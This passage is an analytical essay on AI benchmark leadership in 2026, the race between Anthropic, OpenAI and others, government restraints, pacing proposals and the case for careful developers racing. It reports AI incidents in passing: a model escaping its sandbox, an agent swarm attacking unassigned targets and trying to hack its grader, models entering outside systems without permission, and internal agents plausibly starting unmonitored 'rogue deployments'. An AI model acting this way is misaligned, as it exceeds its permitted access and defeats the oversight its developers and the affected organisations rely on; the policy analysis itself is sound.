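The players in these laboratory races could see exactly who was ahead, but nobody can in AI development, because companies publish little about their best systems. Outsiders have to judge who leads mainly from released models' scores on standard tests. In November 2026, models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had roughly equal top scores on those tests.

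### The gap in November 2026

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems for comparing models. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve almost all of it, so the research group Epoch AI combines dozens of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models that have taken several, and models score higher by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The units are arbitrary, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful, as Globaia, a site that charts the index, points out.

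Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026, scored 174. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, the previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI calculates that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five-point lead is a little over four months of progress.

On 17 November, Epoch reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in about a week, so it must have had the stronger model well under way when Anthropic's came out. The real lead was therefore probably much smaller than the public scores implied. Anthropic would have been wrong to take the five points to mean that it could slow down for four months and stay in front.

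### How often the lead changes hands

Since the start of 2025, the record has passed from one company to another at least seven times. The first five changes in the table come from Epoch's data as of September 2026, and the last two come from its November newsletter.

| Date | New record-holder | Company | Score | Points above the old record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 | 2.0 |
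| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 0.8 |
| Before November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 | 6.5 at most |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | 5 |

The race was less even than the table suggests. Google held the record twice, for 16 and 23 days, while OpenAI held it on more than 90 per cent of the days between the start of 2025 and 9 June 2026. If the leader's caution determined the risk and the public scores were right, the risk depended on OpenAI for nearly all of that time.

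Individual models don't lead for as long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, but Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after it, up to June 2026, and none led for 100 days. The median lead was about seven weeks. The model that ended a lead often came from the same company, so the risk moved to a new system but stayed with the same developer.

Some of the changes in the lead may not have happened. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) overlaps with the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9), the model it supposedly overtook. Epoch also recalculates every score as it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points in an earlier version of the index, which would mean that OpenAI kept the lead in June and that the record changed hands five times rather than seven. When the top two are this close, it makes sense to treat them as tied,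 and under the cautious convention for ties, the less careful of the two sets the risk.

### What the scores miss

Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to do well on certain benchmarks, so the index overrates some models. Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Benchmarks also concentrate on subjects such as coding and neglect many others that are economically valuable, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. A single overall score works because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest. But a catastrophe might depend on one ability, and two models with the same overall score can differ a lot in that ability.

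Rankings can also differ between indexes. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival index, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, where Epoch's index shows a tie.

The larger omission is unreleased models, which count towards the frontier under the leader rule. Epoch's data include Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but neither has a score because the index requires at least four benchmark results. Models can add to the danger before the public has heard of them. In the spring of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human knowing (summarised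 in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026).

METR looked more closely at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have improved by about 29 a year since, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. At the faster rate, a five-point lead equals two months of progress instead of four. METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer unreleased models, which suggests that some of these were well ahead of anything then on sale. METR's estimate is uncertain, because it falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times if the trend includes other companies' models.

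The size of the unreleased models' lead is not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions also make it harder for rivals to judge how capable the models are, and hidden capability makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. There is no comparable public account of the unreleased models at Google, OpenAI or any Chinese company, so nobody can tell from public evidence which developer has the most capable system in the world.

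### How far behind the followers are

The best models with downloadable weights, known as *open-weight* models, come from China, so their lag behind the frontier is currently nearly the same as China's. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the best publicly available closed models and put the gap at about three months. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

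These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores, which cover many abilities, and a developer can be close behind overall while lagging further on one of them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

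The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If so, followers are further behind than most published estimates imply.

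Estimates of how far a model lags can differ by months depending on the index. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. On the Artificial Analysis index, V3 matched a closed model from 9.8 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. On Epoch's index, the first closed models to reach V3's score had come out only three and a half months earlier.

The date of an estimate also matters, because the lag is shortest on the day a new open-weight model appears and then grows until the next one. An estimate from December can therefore differ from one made in October even if nobody's rate of progress has changed. The conversion from points to months depends on the assumed rate of progress. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of eight points, or four months, since January. At 14 points a year, eight points would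 be almost seven months. But the record had just risen from 153 to 162 in a little over five months, and at that rate eight points would be less than five months.

All of these estimates compare only released models. Followers are probably further behind the leaders' best internal systems, unless they are also holding back strong models.

Leads might also grow. If the best AI speeds up AI research, the company that has it gains the most, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this has begun. But the forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the advantage could be hard to keep, because China could probably steal the method for training a very advanced system and could then follow within a few months.

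### From one leader to eight companies

Under the leader rule, only the front-runner's care affects the risk, so oversight should focus on the front-runner. Since March 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held Epoch's record. An inspector could get to know three companies well, and METR's visits show that outsiders can examine internal models if the companies agree.

But a list of past leaders is too short if the aim is to influence whoever leads when a dangerous system arrives. These were the best scores of the companies nearest the record in mid-August 2026, with the gaps converted at 14 points a year:

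| Company | Country | Best score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | United States | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | China | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | United States | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
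| Meta | United States | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The order below the top two has probably changed since, as Google has released Gemini 4 and Moonshot has updated its Kimi model. The table still shows several companies within reach of the lead. On 18 November 2025 Anthropic's best model was 6.1 points behind the record, and less than seven months later Anthropic held it. In August 2026 Moonshot, Google and Alibaba were each at most 6.1 points behind.

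How many companies need oversight depends on how long the oversight takes to set up. An inspector who can start work next week needs to watch only the companies that could lead next month, but a law that takes two years to pass has to cover any company that might lead by then. Scrutiny can vary with each company's chance of leading, so OpenAI and Anthropic deserve much more than Meta, though Meta still deserves some.

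### Two governments, and a few others

All eight companies are American or Chinese. If the leader rule holds, an agreement between those two governments could cover every developer likely to determine the risk, even if no other country signed. Under the weakest-link rule, an unsafe project could escape such an agreement by moving to a country that hadn't signed. Getting every country to sign is slow and difficult, so the possibility of needing only two is probably the most attractive practical consequence of the leader rule.

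Market share doesn't reliably show which developer has the most dangerous system, because it reflects price and convenience as well as capability. A developer could have the most dangerous system in the world and no customers for it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in the use of leading AI models with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The result is only about 1,150, roughly what nine equal providers would produce, and American regulators don't call a market highly concentrated until the index passes 1,800. By that standard, there is no dominant company for regulators to single out.

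Akimitsu finds much higher concentration among the suppliers that AI developers depend on. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives that market the maximum concentration score of 10,000. One firm does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and three supply essentially all of their high-speed memory. The leader rule makes most countries' own AI projects unimportant to the total risk, but the few governments that can decide who buys from these suppliers may still influence who leads, even if they have no leading AI developer.

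### The countries left out

An agreement between two governments would leave nearly everyone else exposed to a risk they had no part in setting. Blomquist and colleagues observe that most of the danger may originate in a handful of countries while the consequences reach every country, and that cooperation on safety could end up involving only a few decision-makers. Developing countries also worry that safety rules written elsewhere will slow their access to the technology. They had a similar fear about limits on emissions, and the United Nations climate convention includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to address it. Under that principle, every country has duties, but the duties differ between countries.

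The leader rule can support a strong version of that principle, because it identifies whose care matters without implying that the same people should decide how much care is enough. A leader on its own ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, and its government would count only its own citizens' losses. The more the outcome depends on one company, the stronger the case for giving outsiders some say over its conduct. Involving more countries has a drawback, since two governments can reach an agreement faster than two hundred. But the two could negotiate the limits between themselves and still be required to publish the evidence and answer to other countries for the remaining risk.

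Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states. If safety is everyone's job, a leading company can point to all the others who haven't done their part, and a treaty can impose uniform duties for a problem that a few countries created.

This is a fair warning about the language, but it doesn't follow from the economics. The term "public good" describes who benefits from something and leaves open who should supply it. Under the leader rule everyone benefits and one developer supplies the care, so responsibility falls on that developer alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, where it is clear who is responsible for what, and building international rules on top of them. Nuclear safety developed in roughly this way. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led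 to US reforms that later contributed to international standards.

### Rules for companies that don't lead yet

Concentrating on the leaders could also leave followers with too few duties. A company that faces no duties until it takes the lead will have to build a safety team and learn to use it just when its system has become the most dangerous one. Some followers still have much safety work to do. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a few months behind the best American models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. When the non-profit SaferAI gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such a model may pose a risk without ever taking the lead.

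One answer is to attach duties to capability instead of rank. A rule covering every developer within ten points of the record would have applied only to the eight companies in the August table, with Z.ai missing it by half a point. Each company would then have been under these duties for several months before it could lead. But the cutoff would rise with the record, so the rule would eventually stop covering a follower whose system was as dangerous as ever. A fixed threshold avoids this but covers more companies every year.

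Either kind of rule needs a measure of capability, and public scores are a poor basis for one. If duties depended on them, a company could avoid those duties by keeping its best model in-house or off the benchmarks. An overseer who watched only the company with the top public score might also be watching the wrong one. Covering all the likely leaders makes that mistake matter less, but it doesn't reveal what any of them has built. To learn that, the overseer would need internal test results, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's report.

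## What leading developers and governments did in 2026

Several times in 2026, a leading American developer limited access to a model or delayed training one, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the government intervened. Outsiders know about these cases, but they can't see most of what the leading AI companies build. Limiting access makes misuse harder, but the developer can still run the model and use it to build the next one. Delaying training also delays systems that the company might never release, so it matters more than limiting access if the most capable system determines the risk.

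### Limits on who could use a model

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software first. That month, Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended test network run by Britain's AISI.

The defenders' head start was probably only a few months. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity, so anyone could have downloaded a model with similar skills sometime between August and November. By December, AISI was reporting that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, which was much better protected.

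The next restriction came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company's Claude Fable 5 had taken Epoch's record three days earlier. Customers got the models back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order issued that June had called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

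These cases show that a government can restrain a leading developer within days and without a new law, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to manage the risk through one or two governments. But outsiders can't check whether officials treat all the leading developers alike. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The rules stayed private, which annoyed smaller labs, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the rules.

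### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI went further after one of its unreleased models escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

The pause didn't visibly weaken OpenAI's position. OpenAI was just behind Anthropic on Epoch's index in mid-August, but it had retaken the record by early November and was roughly level with Anthropic later that month. It may have finished most of the training for its autumn models before the pause, and a company that stops one training run can still refine and release models it has already trained. The pause may also have been short.

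This care was a response to a failure, and would come too late if the failure were a catastrophe. Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI was less careful beforehand. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the newspaper is right, they probably did so while OpenAI held Epoch's record, when its caution mattered more than anyone else's under the leader rule.

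### The call to pace the frontier

At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a slowdown if every competitor joined. Over the next few months, Anthropic began asking for a way to arrange one. In June its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz reported that Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

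In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The statement asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, so its signatories weren't yet committing to slow down.

Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within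 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

He argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in working systems, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

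1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with due regard to the difficulty of checking compliance.

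Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The plan lets companies keep training models, as long as they take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that his company would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). He accepted that a shift towards safety would have a cost, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported. Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the proposal within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and Washington called it a hoax, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

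American companies, at least, had now come close to meeting in words the condition that Hassabis and Amodei had set in January, but they had not agreed on how fast to act. In October, Altman took his employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would soon find out how hard it is to get every developer to accept the same one. The article's subtitle, "How Smart Is Too Smart?", points to one obstacle, which is that developers would have to agree on how to measure capability in order to limit it.

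OpenAI quickly followed the one step a company could take alone. That step could also make the others easier by reducing the secrecy that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

### Whether pacing protects the companies in front

Critics had already accused the July signatories of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the companies those rules are supposed to restrain. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, also listed complaints that the signatories were naive about China and that it was odd to ask Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. The newsletter thought all these criticisms had merit but still saw the argument as a hopeful sign.

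Amodei gave the critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leader that slows down alone loses some of its lead, but if everyone slows down together, it can keep that lead, spend less on the race and face less pressure from newcomers. An agreement could therefore benefit both safety and the leading companies, so their support for it doesn't show which they care about more.

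The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, whereas a cartel would want rules that keep newcomers out. A small company could grow for years before the rules applied to it, and limits on the leaders would help it catch up. But just as it became a serious competitor, it would have to pay for audits and evaluators and wait out mandatory delays, and established companies could meet those requirements more easily.

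On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Competition law normally protects customers from rivals who agree to offer them less, and the plaintiffs see slower improvement as a way of offering less.

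Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The legal risk falls mainly on coordinated slowdowns, because a company that slows down on its own has made no agreement with anyone. But race models suggest that a self-interested company would find a solitary slowdown harder to sustain than a coordinated one.

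### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord says that companies with frontier models should have four layers of controls:

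- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
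- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The wording about outside systems followed several accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

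The accord covers the American companies that matter when the leading developer's caution determines the risk for everyone. Every company that has held Epoch's record since March 2023 signed it, as did five of the eight companies closest to the record in August 2026. The other three, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese. The accord's coverage would probably become the main problem only if one of them took the lead.

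The accord's content is weaker. It creates no legal requirements and no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. An auditor can report whether a company's controls work, but the companies decide how strict those controls should be. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

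On the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors. Staying private may ease some of the pressure on a company to hurry, but 30 billion dollars would also let OpenAI spend heavily on racing its competitors.

In September, the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help one side respond quickly to the other's accident, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

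### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic took the clearest voluntary step of the year on 30 November. It delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until January at the earliest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay and proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the use of AI to improve itself and the pace of development.

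Anthropic's CEO said that no security incident had caused the training delay, and that it would give the company time to protect its model weights and make the model behave more reliably (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He was ready to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety work. Its existing models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

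Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that the pause will last until the company's misuse filters improve, so it has no fixed end.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors, though it can use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Models that lead Epoch's rankings have typically held the record for about seven weeks, so the wait he proposes would often outlast a model's lead. It would therefore do much more than a 14-day wait to reduce what a company gains from using each new model to build the next one before its rivals can respond.

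Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, since Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in mid-November and even a short delay could put Anthropic behind. Anthropic took this risk without waiting for others to agree, whereas in January Amodei had made his support for a slowdown depend on others.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails within hours. A developer gives up far less by endorsing guardrails than by delaying its own training, and as of 5 December it was too early to know whether any rival would match Anthropic's delay.

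Anthropic's motives for the delay are hard to separate. It had gone public 11 days before the announcement, and its shares had fallen below their offer price of 83 dollars the previous week. They rose by about 8 per cent to 98.85 dollars in early trading on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was also facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. If investors welcomed the delay, it may have slowed Anthropic without reducing its profit. That would have given the company a commercial reason to delay, though it couldn't have been sure in advance how the market would respond.

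In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it is against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". A company's motive for caution matters to people exposed to the risk mostly because it helps predict what the company will do later. For example, a company that slows down to please investors may speed up again when they lose patience.

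### Whether anyone has slowed down

Public scores show no slowdown. Epoch's record score rose from 162.5 in mid-August to 174 on 9 November, a gain that would have taken almost ten months, rather than less than three, at the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. Two of the main expressions of support for pacing, from Altman and Hassabis, came during that period.

These figures are a poor test of the promises, though. Companies had probably started building the autumn's models well before September, and Anthropic's delay can't affect scores until the date the delayed model would otherwise have come out. Even then, nobody could reliably detect a six-week delay from one model's score. Six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points at that trend, or 3.3 points at the faster rate that METR's work at Anthropic suggested, and Epoch's 90 per cent range for Claude Fable 5 was 6.5 points wide. Evaluators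 inside the company could confirm the delay much more easily, because they could see when pretraining began and how much computing power it used.

They still couldn't show how fast the company would have moved otherwise. Anthropic might have needed some of the six weeks anyway to secure its weights, and OpenAI might have stopped to repair its sandbox regardless of what anyone said about pacing. Rivals also complicate the comparison, because if OpenAI speeds up in response to Anthropic slowing down, the frontier may reach a given level almost as soon, with a different company in front.

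The two voluntary delays in training are also a very small sample. They come from two American companies that had watched each other's accidents and answered to many of the same critics, so they aren't independent cases. No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have chosen to delay training for safety in 2026, but Chinese companies may disclose less about such decisions.

This evidence suggests that leading developers sometimes restrain themselves, but for weeks rather than years, and that rivals readily match promises that don't slow them down. It is much less clear that rivals will match a delay.

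### What each company will do if a rival cuts corners

A company's written safety policy gives some idea of what it will do when restraint hurts its business. All three companies that have led Epoch's index since 2023 have policies that let them depart from their commitments if competitors take less care.

Anthropic had promised not to release potentially unsafe models, but it changed this policy in February 2026. According to the critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the promise no longer holds if another company has released such a model first. TIME reported at the time that under the new policy Anthropic does promise a delay if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

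OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework say that whether the company adopts its own measures depends partly on what the rest of the industry does.

| Company | What it may do if a rival takes less care | Conditions or limits |
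|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release a potentially unsafe model after a rival has released one | Promises to delay if it believes it is ahead and the risk is significant |
| OpenAI | Relax its own requirements | Must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds no meaningful risk of severe harm and remain more protective |
| Google DeepMind | Decline to adopt some of its protective measures | Treats some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do little good unless others adopt them too |

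Anthropic's version comes close to making the leader rule company policy, because the company promises to take more care when it leads. But Anthropic itself judges who is ahead. It and OpenAI were so close in November that each could have argued that it wasn't the leader. If both had had such a clause and made that argument, neither would have had to slow down, even though one of them probably had the world's most capable system.

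This exception can also let a careless follower raise the risk before it takes the lead, by prompting the leader to lower its own care. In the earlier example, Lab A leads with care of 0.7 and Lab C trails with care of 0.3. Suppose C reaches a dangerous level of capability and releases its system without overtaking A. If A responds by lowering its care to 0.3, total safety under the leader rule also falls to 0.3, the same result as under weakest-link. If A has to remain more protective than C, as OpenAI's condition requires, it might lower its care only to 0.5.

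In a passage of its new policy quoted by Futurism, Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also argued that a developer that falls behind can't do safety research on the most advanced systems.

There is a fairly good case for letting developers out of their safety commitments when rivals are less careful, if the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get a model that will help them build a weapon, a second model with the same ability adds less harm than the first. The case is much weaker if the danger is losing control of a system, because each powerful model that a company trains and runs adds its own chance of failure, however careless its rivals are.

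## Whether a careful developer should race to stay ahead

Anthropic's argument that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused can support a much broader conclusion:

1. Some developer will build the most capable AI.
2. That developer's care will determine the risk for everyone.
3. We are more careful than whoever would probably lead instead.
4. So we should try to lead.

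"We" can be a company or a country, and people have made the argument for both.

### The company's case and the country's case

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls the company's work a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, because the recipe is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast".

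For countries, he proposes that democracies deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment to make them. This would slow the autocracies by a few years, and democracies could use that buffer to build AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It estimated the American lead at the time as "at least several months".

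Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in more military terms in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wants the United States to build the largest computing clusters, stop China from stealing its research and then "cash in" part of its lead. It might, for example, delay for six months in the middle of an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. He thinks there would be time for this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

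Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Once the United States was clearly winning, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons.

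These proposals rest on similar premises but call for different actions, each with its own drawbacks. A company can enter a race it could have stayed out of, a leader can keep its existing lead, and a country can try to extend its lead.

### When entering lowers the risk

Suppose the existing leader has a chance *p*₀ of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company with a lower chance, *pₑ*, is thinking of entering the race, and has a chance *w* of becoming the leader. Its entry also makes the race tighter, which adds *r* to the risk whoever leads. Under the leader rule, the risk is *p*₀ if the company stays out. If it enters, the risk is

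(1 − *w*)*p*₀ + *wpₑ* + *r*.

Entry therefore lowers the risk only if

*r* < *w*(*p*₀ − *pₑ*).

If the existing leader's chance of failure is 20 per cent, the entrant's is 10 per cent and the entrant has a 30 per cent chance of leading, the right-hand side is 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.03. Entry therefore reduces the overall risk only if the tighter race adds less than three percentage points, even though the entrant is half as likely to fail as the existing leader. The limit is low because there is a 70 per cent chance that the existing leader stays ahead, now with a new rival close behind. For a late entrant with a 10 per cent chance of leading, the limit is one percentage point.

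Three points is a small allowance by the standards of race models. In the simplest one, where the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, halving a lead of 0.3 raised the risk by 25 points. That figure comes from an invented example, and nobody has measured any of the four quantities for a real company. But under this condition, being more careful than the leader isn't enough to justify entering.

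### Would somebody else get there anyway?

The argument for racing depends on the claim that somebody else would reach a dangerous level of capability about as soon if the careful developer held back. This is stronger than the claim that somebody will lead, which is trivially true because some developer is always the most capable. The stronger claim is quite plausible for a single American company, since several rivals are within months of the frontier and losing one company would delay the rest very little.

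Whether to race is less clear for a country. In January, Amodei called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every democracy stopped. By September he was proposing a slowdown that would eventually include those countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which have a commercial interest in it. Industries and armed services have exaggerated foreign threats for similar reasons before.

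This is evidence about the Chinese government's aims, but Chinese companies can get close to the frontier even if their government isn't aiming for superintelligence. By December the best Chinese models were only about three months behind. Doubt about those aims still matters because, as Rendall and colleagues also warn, China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is. If the United States races because it assumes China will, it could therefore lead China to do so.

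### What if the leader's care is not enough?

So far the calculation has assumed that a safe first arrival protects everyone from later developers. Let *q* again be the probability that it does, and suppose for simplicity that the existing leader and the entrant are the only two developers, that their failures are independent and that a tighter race adds no risk. If the entrant stays out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it enters, the risk is

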